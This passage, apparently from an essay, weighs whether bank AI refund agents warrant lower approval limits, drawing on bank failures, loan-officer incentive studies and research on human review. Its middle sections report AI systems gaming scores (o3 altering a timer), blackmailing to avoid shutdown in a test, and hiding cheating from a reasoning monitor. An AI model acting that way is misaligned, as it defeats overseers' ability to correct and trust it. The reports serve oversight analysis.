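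Commonwealth Bank's fault would have been even easier to find, because it affected 95% of the reportable deposits. An auditor who picked two large machine deposits and looked for their reports would almost certainly have noticed it. But a check that started from the filed reports would have found nothing wrong. The fault lasted because nobody started from the deposits and checked that each had a report.

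Wells Fargo's error was harder to spot. The 3,200 accounts averaged about 36 a month nationwide, and each looked like an ordinary refusal. Staff found the cause in 2013 but misjudged its effect and didn't confirm that their correction had worked. A single correction that applies to every case is an advantage only if it is right, and this one left the fault in place for more than four years.

Tracing also worked much better in Australia because each missed deposit carried the same code and the bank could find them all with a search. An agent's misreading leaves no such code, but a bank could run a year's 300,000 refund claims through the corrected agent and have staff review every decision that changed, which it could never do with a clerk. If the agent's decisions vary at random on 1% of claims, though, about 3,000 of those changes will be false leads. The search is more practical if the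 bank kept records of the agent's reasoning, because staff can then start with the claims in which the agent cited the misread rule.

Even a complete list of the affected cases can't undo all the harm. About A$17.5 million of the late-reported deposits were linked to money-laundering syndicates that police were investigating, and they needed the reports at the time. In a separate fault, a blank data field disrupted automatic monitoring of 778,370 accounts at various times between October 2012 and October 2015. The court noted that nobody can know how many transactions went unmonitored. The argument about correction is strongest for small refunds, where the bank can credit or recover the money, and weakest for foreclosures.

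### Errors that fall on one group

A customer who gets an unfair answer from one clerk may get a fair one from another, but an agent may give the same wrong answer every time. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the 20% is error, but the models rejected many of the same people.

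Suppose the refund agent refuses every valid claim that comes with a receipt in a foreign language, and these are 0.5% of claims. It then wrongly refuses six customers a day. The overall error rate is the same as before, and the bank saves money, so no alarm about payouts will go off. If the supervisor samples only refunds that the agent paid, she will never see these cases.

Wells Fargo made this kind of error when it wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and, from July 2013 to September 2018, didn't assess whether they qualified for certain loan modifications. Customers will struggle to appeal against a decision they haven't been told about.

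But a uniform bias is easier to test for. The bank can give the agent pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name or the language of the receipt, and count how often the decision changes. Toles and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting names from different languages into bank statements. Testing twenty clerks this way would take far longer, and they would probably guess the purpose of the test. So the argument about correction holds here if the bank runs the test, includes refused claims in its samples, and thinks of the right groups to compare.

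### Weaknesses that outsiders learn to exploit

The variance formula treats p as fixed, as if wrong claims arrived by chance, but fraudsters choose which claims to send. Suppose one clerk in twenty always accepts a certain kind of doctored receipt. A fraudster can't choose the clerk, so only one in twenty attempts works, and 60 payments would take about 1,200 attempts. The refusals would attract attention long before the 60th payment. If the agent has the same weakness, every attempt works, and 60 claims of $500 bring in $30,000 with no refusals.

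Several banks may also share the same weakness. If two banks run their refund agents on the same model, a fraudster who finds a trick that works at one will try it at the other. The FSB has warned that reliance on common models can make institutions behave alike, though it was mainly concerned about markets under stress.

Commonwealth Bank left such a weakness open in its cash machines after learning about it. People could deposit cash anonymously at hundreds of locations, with no daily limit, and transfer it abroad immediately. Deposits grew from A$868,825 in May 2012, with five machines, to about A$1.7 billion in May 2017, with 805. Most of that growth may have come from honest customers. But by July 2015 the bank had evidence that criminal syndicates were laundering several million dollars through the machines, and it relied on software that flagged suspicious deposits after they were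 made.

In November 2017 Commonwealth Bank introduced a daily limit of A$20,000, but it covered only deposits made with the bank's own cards into personal accounts. Customers could still exceed it by using other banks' cards, or several of Commonwealth Bank's. The bank fixed this in April 2018 by limiting each account to A$10,000 a day in most cases, whichever card people used. In the agreed statement, it accepted that introducing daily limits earlier would have disrupted the laundering.

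## Whether an agent that cannot be punished should have less authority

Speed and repeated errors would be a problem with any approver that decided 1,200 cases a day in the same way. Another argument for giving agents less authority is that a bank can punish a clerk who misuses her limit but can't punish software.

Discipline does several jobs for a bank. It deters, because a clerk who expects to lose her job for paying a friend's false claim has a reason not to pay it. It takes unsuitable people out of the post. It shows customers that someone answers for a wrong decision. Occasionally it also compensates the bank, when an employee repays what she took. The argument for a lower limit relies mainly on deterrence:

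1. A staff limit is safe partly because the bank punishes people who misuse it.
2. A bank can't punish an AI agent.
3. So the same limit is less safe when an agent has it.
4. So the agent should have a lower limit.

Line 3 follows only if the agent needs deterring as much as the clerk does, and nothing else does the work of punishment.

### How punishment makes a limit safe

Economists call the underlying problem *moral hazard*, which arises when one party bears the cost of another's conduct and can't fully observe it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analysed how an employer should pay someone whose effort it can't see. Pay should depend on results and on any other signal that adds information about effort. But results also depend on luck, and most employees dislike having their income depend on it, so the best contract ties only part of their pay to results.

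A simple calculation shows how this bears on approval limits. Suppose a clerk could approve a false refund of amount L and keep the money. The bank catches her with probability q, in which case she repays the money and also suffers a loss of F, mainly from losing her job. The theft doesn't pay if qF is greater than (1 − q)L, which is the same as

q > L ÷ (L + F)

If F is $50,000, a $500 limit is safe from this clerk as long as the bank has more than a 1% chance of catching her. The chance must be more than 9% for a $5,000 limit and more than 91% for a $500,000 limit. If F is zero, q, the chance of catching her, would have to be greater than 1, so no amount of checking would deter her.

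*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. Suppose an extra hour on a loan application takes effort the loan officer values at $30 and cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss by one percentage point. The hour is worth $100 to the bank, but if the bank can take at most $2,000 from her, it is worth only $20 to her, and she skips it. In an earlier article, Shavell gave this as a reason to prefer safety rules set in advance over lawsuits afterwards. An approval limit is such a rule, so his reasoning seems to support a low limit for an agent, which owns nothing.

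But bank staff can't pay for most of the harm they might cause either. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper studied Indian loan officers whose median income was about 240,000 rupees a year and who assessed a median loan of 283,214 rupees. They point out that the sums loan officers decide on typically far exceed any penalty a bank could enforce. If a KGB branch head on the same salary approved a loan of 10 lakh rupees and the bank lost all of it, the loss would equal about four years of his pay. The threat of dismissal is large compared with a $500 refund but small compared with a large loan, so an agent's immunity from punishment makes less difference for large loans.

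### What happened when loan officers had to answer for their loans

Studies of banks give premise 1 good support, although they measure the quality of decisions and reports, not whether approval limits are safe. Cole and colleagues asked 206 officers from several banks to assess real loan applications whose outcomes the lender already knew. In each session an officer saw six files, four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had refused. Pay schemes were assigned at random. Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, 10 for refusing a loan and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. A tougher scheme deducted money for approving a loan that defaulted.

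Under the tougher scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, about 3% of the median loan, and officers approved only slightly fewer loans. When the researchers paid for every approval instead, approvals rose by about eight percentage points. These were small sums in a laboratory, and nobody could lose a job. Even so, officers paid for every approval turned down some applications, which suggests that they also cared about their reputations.

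Consequences had less effect when they came later. In some sessions officers had to pay to read parts of a file, and the tougher scheme led them to buy about 1.2 more sections than the basic scheme did. This improvement disappeared when the researchers delayed the tougher scheme's payments by three months. A bank usually takes months to learn that a loan was a mistake, so the threat of punishment is weakest for the decisions that put the most money at risk.

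A reform in China provides evidence from real lending. Before 2002, groups of officers at a large state-owned bank rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), and nobody was individually responsible for a rating. The bank then made individual officers sign the ratings and answer for bad loans that resulted from inaccurate ones. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) compares 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from after it. Almost no borrowers got either of the two lowest ratings before the reform. More than 5% did afterwards, even though borrowers' finances had improved on average. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year tended to get slightly better ratings than similar firms that hadn't before the reform, and worse ones after it. Ratings also became better at predicting default.

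The reform came as China was opening its banking market and lending was growing quickly, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that officers who feared blame may simply have avoided the highest ratings. Even with personal liability, a committee of senior branch officials still voted on each loan, because the bank didn't want to give one or a few officers too much power.

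Punishment can also make staff hide their mistakes. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina who rated their borrowers' risk every month. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year of managing it went on to manage 15% fewer firms, so officers had a reason not to report trouble. By the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the ratings were almost useless for predicting default, since firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest, once the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings.

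The bank's policy was to move officers to different borrowers after three years. As that date approached, their ratings became much better at predicting default, and firms rated 2 became 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The officers knew that a successor would soon review the same firms, and bad news exposed by a successor damaged an officer's career two to four times as much as bad news the officer reported first. The bank's computer also rated every firm from its accounts and repayment record, and its ratings did not show this improvement. Career concerns could not affect the computer's ratings, but those ratings also left out what the officers learned from visiting the firms.

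### Whether an agent needs deterring

Line 3 depends on the assumption that an agent that cannot be punished is like a clerk who cannot be punished. But a clerk needs deterring because she has her own reasons to misuse her limit, such as debts, a friend with a false claim, or a bonus that depends on volume. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) found that when an American bank started to pay loan officers by volume, the share of applications they approved rose by 31%. The loans they made were also 15% larger and 28% more likely to default.

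The agent gets no bonus and can't spend a refund. In the deterrence calculation, L is what the approver gains, which for a thief is the whole refund. If the agent gains nothing, there is no temptation for F to outweigh. A bank that gave its agent a lower limit because punishment can't deter it would be guarding against a motive the agent doesn't have.

This reply covers theft and bribery well, but not everything that can go wrong when an approver works towards a target. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, describes a bank whose lending rules relied on a computer score and whose officers earned more by lending more. When an applicant fell just short of the required score, officers tried different inputs until the application passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. An agent could do the same without a bonus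 if its instructions reward completed applications and it can rerun the score, and it could try dozens of variations in the time an officer needs for one.

AI systems have gamed their scores in similar ways. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of programming tasks. In one attempt, it changed the timer that measured its program's speed so that the program appeared fast. On another set, it cheated in only eight of 1,087 attempts. METR thought o3 probably cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code. In Rupawalla's 2026 banking tests, Gemini split a credit in two to satisfy an imagined evaluator.

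An agent can have something like a motive, even though it has no use for money. The score its developers trained it to raise, or the target in its instructions, can influence it as a bonus influences a loan officer. But the bank and its supplier choose these goals and can change them, whereas a bank can't remove a clerk's private motives, such as gambling debts. A bank that finds its agent paying doubtful claims to close cases faster should stop rewarding speed. If it only lowered the approval limit, the agent would still have the same reason to pay doubtful claims below the new limit.

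### Retraining and withdrawal compared with dismissal

Premise 2 also needs some qualification, because developers do penalise AI models during training. In reinforcement learning, they score a model's attempts and adjust it to produce more of the high-scoring behaviour. A low score resembles a reprimand, but it works by changing the model directly, whereas deterrence relies on a person foreseeing the penalty and deciding to avoid it.

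Threatening an agent in its instructions, the closest equivalent to a warning letter, seems to achieve little. *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You, But Will You Care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering models tips or threatening them before difficult exam questions had no consistent effect on their overall scores. The questions tested knowledge, so the results don't show whether a threat would make an agent more honest. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models, including its own Claude Opus 4, in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of attempts. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave at a refund desk. But it does count against the idea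 that the threat of removal makes a model behave better.

Penalties in training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. The Argentine loan officers similarly hid bad news about their borrowers. A bank gets more honest reports from both people and models if it doesn't punish the reporting itself.

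An agent compares best with staff on how easily a bank can remove an unsuitable approver. In the Indian experiment, officers at the 75th percentile of effort read about 45% more of each file than those at the 25th. When reading was free, the tougher pay scheme increased the amount read by only about 8%. The choice of officer therefore mattered more than what the officer stood to lose. A bank can choose among agents more carefully than among recruits, because it can give every candidate the same 3,000 old refunds and compare the results. It can also withdraw an agent without a notice period or a disciplinary hearing.

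A bank can withdraw an agent that makes bad decisions, but it is less certain that it would. If the bank dismisses one of twenty clerks, the other nineteen can cover her work by deciding about 63 refunds a day each instead of 60. If it withdraws the agent that replaced all twenty, nobody is left to decide 1,200 refunds a day, so a manager will be tempted to leave a doubtful agent running while the supplier investigates. Switching to another model may not help much, since models often make the same mistakes. The bank can keep enough trained staff or an older system to take over, but that costs part of what it saved by using the agent.

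Dismissing a clerk for paying false claims also shows her colleagues what the bank will punish. Withdrawing an agent teaches other agents nothing unless somebody changes them too. But the people who choose, configure and supervise agents can learn from a withdrawal, and the bank can punish those people.

### A person who answers for the agent

Many proposals for governing agents therefore make a human accountable. JPMorgan Chase asked for "named human accountability" and distinguished it from oversight, which covers monitoring, reviewing and intervening. An owner may answer for the refund agent without looking at each refund, if someone samples the decisions or an alarm flags unusual-looking ones. JPMorgan wants the arrangement to depend on the agent's role, its independence and the risk involved. The bank doesn't say in its letter what should happen to an owner whose agent goes wrong.

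In its *Response to Consultation*, MSP Advisory (2026) urged the FSB to adopt something stricter. It objected that responsibility matrices, charts of who does what, "distribute responsibility; they do not concentrate accountability." It wanted a named executive to accept in writing the risk that remains after controls, both before a high-stakes system goes live and after each important change, including a supplier's new version of the model. It estimated that this would take one signature for each use. The consultancy illustrated the idea with a composite case, not a real bank, so there is no evidence yet of how executives behave when they have to sign.

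MSP Advisory's model is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Banks must also certify each year that certain other employees are fit for their roles. These have included staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms, so the regime already covers people responsible for software.

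Regulators have used the regime after a technology failure. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and it paid £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. He hadn't written the software, but the regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main technology supplier adequately, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An owner who accepts a new model on the supplier's word could make the same mistake.

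Abarca's fine was about a thousandth of what TSB paid in fines and redress. It may have deterred other executives, but it compensated nobody. The bank pays compensation, as it usually does when a clerk makes a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurance, however, could differ between agents and staff. Banks commonly insure themselves against theft by employees, and a policy that covers only employee dishonesty may not cover a payment made by an agent.

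The bank's own liability also weakens the argument for a lower limit. An agent can't be deterred, but the bank sets its limit. On a refund desk, the bank bears the whole cost of a wrong payment, so it already has a reason to choose the limit carefully. That incentive is weaker when the loss falls on someone else, as it did on the Wells Fargo customers who lost their homes. In such cases, the bank's caution depends on what courts and regulators make it pay.

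### How a named owner changes incentives

A named owner restores deterrence, but the deterrence affects different decisions. Fear of dismissal may make a clerk look twice at a receipt. It can affect how thoroughly an owner tests the agent, how quickly she responds to an alarm and whether she accepts an update, but not how the agent handles a particular receipt. The agent decides about 300,000 refunds a year, so an error rate of 0.5% would mean 1,500 wrong decisions, and it would be absurd to discipline her for each one. The British test of reasonable steps suits her position better because it depends on whether she managed the risk competently.

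When clerks approved payments, each clerk answered for her own decisions and the head of the desk answered for supervising them. When an agent approves them, the clerks' share of responsibility either disappears or passes to the agent's owner. The agent could approve up to $1.2 million over two days. If the owner's own approval limit is $5,000, she answers for 240 times what the bank would let her approve alone. The head of the old desk was in a similar position, but the twenty people beneath her could also lose their jobs.

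The lending studies suggest that holding an owner personally liable could make her too cautious. Chinese officers who had to sign their ratings may have rated borrowers lower to protect themselves, and an owner might set the agent's limit lower than the bank would want for the same reason. She would be blamed for a wrong $400 refund, but not for the delay if a person had to approve it.

The Argentine study suggests that the agent's owner might also hide problems. An owner who recommended the agent has reason to describe its errors as early problems that will pass, just as loan officers were reluctant to downgrade firms they had lent to. A bank could respond as the Argentine bank did, by giving the agent to a new owner every few years. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, argues that rotation can backfire when information is hard to verify, because the bank then can't tell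 whether the old officer or the new one caused a problem. An agent's decisions leave records that a new owner can recheck, so rotation should work better for agents than for judgments about a borrower's character.

### When the owner had no control

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. People are responsible for a machine when they know how it works and can control what it does. If a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither meets that condition. Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

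Naming an owner may hide this gap instead of closing it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person, who may have had little control over it, gets the blame, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where the pilots suddenly had to take over after the autopilot disconnected.

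A refund desk could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose the bank makes a clerk accountable for confirming the agent's larger refunds, gives her a few seconds for each and disciplines her when a false claim gets through. She didn't choose the agent or set the pace, and she can't change either. The bank could then show its regulator that it had punished someone, while the people who set that pace kept their jobs. The British regime is less prone to this because it starts with senior managers, but they may also lack control over an agent that runs on an outside supplier's model. JPMorgan told the FSB that a bank's ability to test and supervise such agents may depend on what the supplier will disclose.

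Matthias's argument is strongest for individual decisions. The bank may not have been able to foresee that the agent would misread one particular receipt. But it had measured the agent's error rate, so someone could foresee that it would misread some receipts, and someone decided how many refunds it would handle before anyone checked. It is fair to hold a person responsible for those choices if she could make them differently. Before naming her as the accountable person, the bank can check that she is able to stop the agent without asking permission, refuse an update, see the error figures and get funding for checks. If she can't do these things, the accountable person should be whoever can.

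A lower limit would only partly close any gap that remains. It would reduce the amount of money for which nobody is accountable, but it wouldn't apply to refusals, so a family that an agent wrongly refused a loan modification would still have nobody to blame.

### Two approvers with the same error rate

Suppose that a clerk and an agent each decide 60 refunds a day. Both get 0.5% wrong, their errors are equally scattered, and a supervisor rechecks the same share of their work. If a wrong decision loses the bank $80 on average, each one's errors cost it an average of 60 × 0.5% × $80 = $24 a day. The only difference is that the bank can punish the clerk. Should the agent have a lower limit?

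Giving the clerk a higher limit than the agent because the bank can punish her counts punishment twice. Her 0.5% error rate already includes the effect of discipline, without which she might be less careful and get 0.8% wrong. The agent reached 0.5% without the threat of punishment, so a higher limit would reward the clerk for needing that threat to do as well.

The better objection is that the 0.5% describes only the cases the bank has seen. The clerk's fear of dismissal still restrains her in situations nobody tested, such as the first time a stranger offers her money to approve a claim. The agent has no such general reason to behave well, so the prospect of punishment won't make it hesitate when it meets a trick its tests didn't cover. But the stranger's money tempts only the clerk. Equal records don't show which of them is more likely to fail in a new situation, so the bank can find out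 only by testing both on unusual cases, including bribes for the clerk and deception for the agent.

This uncertainty might justify a lower limit for an agent with a short record, as it would for a new clerk, but it doesn't justify a permanent difference. The difference in punishability also doesn't grow with the amount at stake, because a threat that outweighs the gain from a false $500 refund may not outweigh the gain from a $500,000 one. That is why banks don't rely on the threat of dismissal to protect large loans. They require approval from a second person or a committee, and they can require the same for an agent.

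Customers may still have a reason to care who decides. A person who loses her home because of a wrong decision can reasonably want someone to explain it and face consequences, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than a loan officer would. The bank could provide this by naming someone who answers for the decision and had the power to prevent it, but lowering the agent's approval limit would not.

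## What lower limits cost and what human review catches

Cutting the refund agent's limit from $500 to $100 sends every refund above $100 to a human reviewer. These reviews cost money and catch only some of the agent's mistakes. The lower limit doesn't make the agent more accurate, so its value depends on how much the reviews cost and how many mistakes they catch.

### The amount at which a review pays for itself

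Suppose an agent decides to pay L dollars, and the bank can have a person review the decision before the money leaves. Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of one review. Assume the bank loses the whole amount of a wrong payment.

Without a review, the bank expects to lose p × L on the decision. With a review, it expects to lose (1 − d) × p × L, and it also pays c. The review therefore saves d × p × L, and it is worthwhile when

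d × p × L > c

The break-even amount, L*, is the payment at which the saving equals the cost:

L* = c ÷ (d × p)

Rechecking a refund takes a clerk eight minutes, which costs $6 if her time costs the bank $45 an hour. The table uses that cost and three invented combinations of p and d.

| Agent's error rate (p) | Share of errors that reviewers catch (d) | Break-even amount (L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | $2,000 |
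| 0.2% | 60% | $5,000 |
| 0.5% | 20% | $6,000 |

A more accurate agent has a higher break-even amount because reviewers have fewer errors to find. Poor reviewers also raise it, but only because their reviews prevent less of the loss. The agent in the last row is no safer despite its $6,000 break-even amount, since the bank still expects to lose 0.5% of whatever the agent pays out.

All three amounts are far above $500. Suppose that 300 of the desk's 1,200 daily refunds are for more than $100, and that these average $200. With a $100 limit, reviewing them would take 40 hours a day, so the bank would need five clerks, who would cost $1,800 a day. The agent's errors on those refunds would cost 0.5% × $60,000 = $300 a day. The reviewers would prevent 60% of that, or $180, so the bank would spend $10 for every dollar it saved.

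Reviewing a $500 refund would break even only if the agent got 2% of refunds wrong, twice the clerks' rate. Clerks get 1% wrong, so the formula puts their break-even amount at $1,000, yet the bank limits them to $500. Either the bank cares about something besides its average loss, or it set the limit without doing this calculation.

### What the formula leaves out

The harm from a wrong payment can be larger or smaller than the amount paid. If the bank can recover 80% of the money it wrongly pays, each mistake costs a fifth as much and the break-even amount rises from $2,000 to $10,000. If a mistake causes harm worth ten times the amount paid, for example because a customer then misses a mortgage payment, the break-even amount falls to $200.

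The formula also uses an average error rate, but an agent's errors can come in runs that share a cause. On the agent's bad day, when 5.5% of refunds are wrong, the break-even amount is only about $180. A reviewer who notices the same mistake three times in a morning can also have the agent stopped, which prevents the mistake from recurring in refunds she wouldn't review. This is a good reason to have people review some of the agent's work, although a limit sends them only the largest refunds and the mistake may be in the small ones.

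Reviews may also deter fraudsters. Someone who knows that a person examines every claim above $100 may not try a false claim for $450. But he may file five claims for $90 each instead, so the effect could be small.

Reviewers can do more harm than good if they overturn correct decisions. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong (p) and a clerk catches 60% of those (d), she corrects three in every 1,000. If she also rejects 0.5% of the correct ones, she creates about five new errors. A bank that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch will overestimate the value of review.

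Human review may be useful even if it rarely changes a decision. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that a bank may need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability, but should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

### The price of human oversight

Pan also cites McKinsey's estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. *Where AI agents pay off*, the source of the figure, puts the cost of running the AI model at 20–25%. The estimate is only a rough guide to one kind of work, as it rests on the analysis of McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. McKinsey expects oversight's share to fall where the work is more predictable and has fewer compliance requirements.

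An agent can still save money even if people review some of its work. When an agent opens accounts for new customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10–20% of its cases. In McKinsey's illustrative example, the full cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. On the refund desk, a $100 limit would send 25% of cases to people, and the bank would keep five of its twenty clerks.

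A manager who wants to cut that bill can tell the clerks to work faster. If a review takes two minutes instead of eight, c falls from $6 to $1.50. But if the clerks then catch only 10% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even amount rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and the cheaper review is worse value. The bank can easily see what it saves on wages, but it won't see the missed errors unless somebody looks for them.

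### How many errors people catch

The 60% in these examples may be optimistic. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, traditionally asks the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they do examine at least some plans.

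A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate program judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

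Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. A bank clerk who might lose her job would probably do better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

If the clerks caught 13.6% of the agent's errors and still took eight minutes over each refund, the break-even amount would be about $8,800. But people who approve requests by habit spend less time on each one. A ten-second glance costs about 12 cents, so at the same catch rate it would pay for itself on any refund above about $180. The danger is that the bank may mistake these glances for thorough review and relax its other controls.

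In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes contained a silent fault, meaning one that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, while feeling highly confident. Most wrong refunds would be silent faults, because the payment goes through, the customer is happy, and only the reason for paying is wrong.

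A reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its work can miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people supervise an agent that uses websites. One participant, who ordered a pizza and two side dishes, believed the agent's log when it showed three items in the basket, but the basket contained only two. A refund clerk would run the same risk by reading the agent's summary of a claim without opening the original transaction.

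The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is too small to settle how much a better display could help, but banks have reason to measure catch rates directly, since reviewers could become faster and more confident without catching more errors.

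### What changes the catch rate

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people become less careful as requests accumulate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence over several months of real work, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

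These reviewers may have been right to approve more. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which makes carelessness more plausible. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code were better, so the drop in comments doesn't rule out improvement.

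If a heavier workload does reduce the share of errors clerks catch, lowering the limit can weaken protection where the bank most needs it. With a $400 limit, the refund desk would send 12 cases a day to one clerk. With a $100 limit, it would send 300 cases a day to five clerks, or 60 each. If their catch rate then fell from 60% to 20%, the bank would catch two-thirds fewer errors among its largest refunds, though it would also catch some among the smaller ones.

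Reviewers' decisions also depend on how much effort a refusal takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A refund system that approves with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal creates the same obstacle. The bank could ask for a short reason in both cases.

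Reviewers often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that how users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent take every action without asking them, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effects. Some reports had both problems. A bank clerk would have the same difficulty judging a request that showed a transaction code but not the total leaving the bank.

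Some reviewers may also do better than others on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of participants from the public followed wrong advice from an AI system, against 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The Academy selects its cadets as well as training them, so the difference doesn't show that training bank staff would halve their errors.

Better tools can improve both d and c. American courts often grant creditors default judgments because the people they sued never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether debt collectors' paperwork meets the legal requirements. With the assistant, reviewers' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance of the debt and 48% fewer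 in checking the debtor's address.

If a similar tool halved the errors that refund clerks missed, d would rise from 60% to 80%. If it also cut the cost of a review by a quarter, to $4.50, the break-even amount would fall from $2,000 to about $1,100. But the assistant in that study helped people judge documents, and helping them judge another AI system's decision may be harder, particularly if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the agent.

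### How thorough a review should be

The formula treats d and c as separate numbers, but reviewers usually catch more when they spend longer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written drafts based on companies' financial statements. The researchers planted errors in the drafts and limited how many lines of the statements the reviewer could look up. It caught 32% of the errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

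The results don't directly measure how people perform, and each figure comes from only 25 faulty drafts, but they allow a useful calculation. Suppose each look-up costs $1 and the agent's error rate is 0.5%.

| Look-ups | Errors caught | Cost of the review | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | $1 | $625 |
| 3 | 48% | $3 | $1,250 |
| 9 | 100% | $9 | $1,800 |

A bank with these figures shouldn't review payments below $625. From $625 to about $2,350, one look-up is the best value, because doing nine would save less in extra errors caught than the additional $8 it costs. Above that, all nine are worth doing. If the bank set a single approval limit and reviewed everything above it the same way, it would spend too much on reviewing payments just over the limit and too little on reviewing large ones.

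### Citigroup's Revlon payment

Banks often protect larger payments by adding signatures. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% and the first reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 0.2% of payments are still wrong. A second review that costs $6 and has the same catch rate breaks even on payments of $5,000, and a third on payments of $12,500. This is a reasonable justification for successive levels of approval, but it assumes that each reviewer catches 60% of the errors that earlier reviewers missed.

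That assumption failed at Citigroup in August 2020, with no AI involved. Citigroup was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), it intended to send them $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, and covered the difference with its own money.

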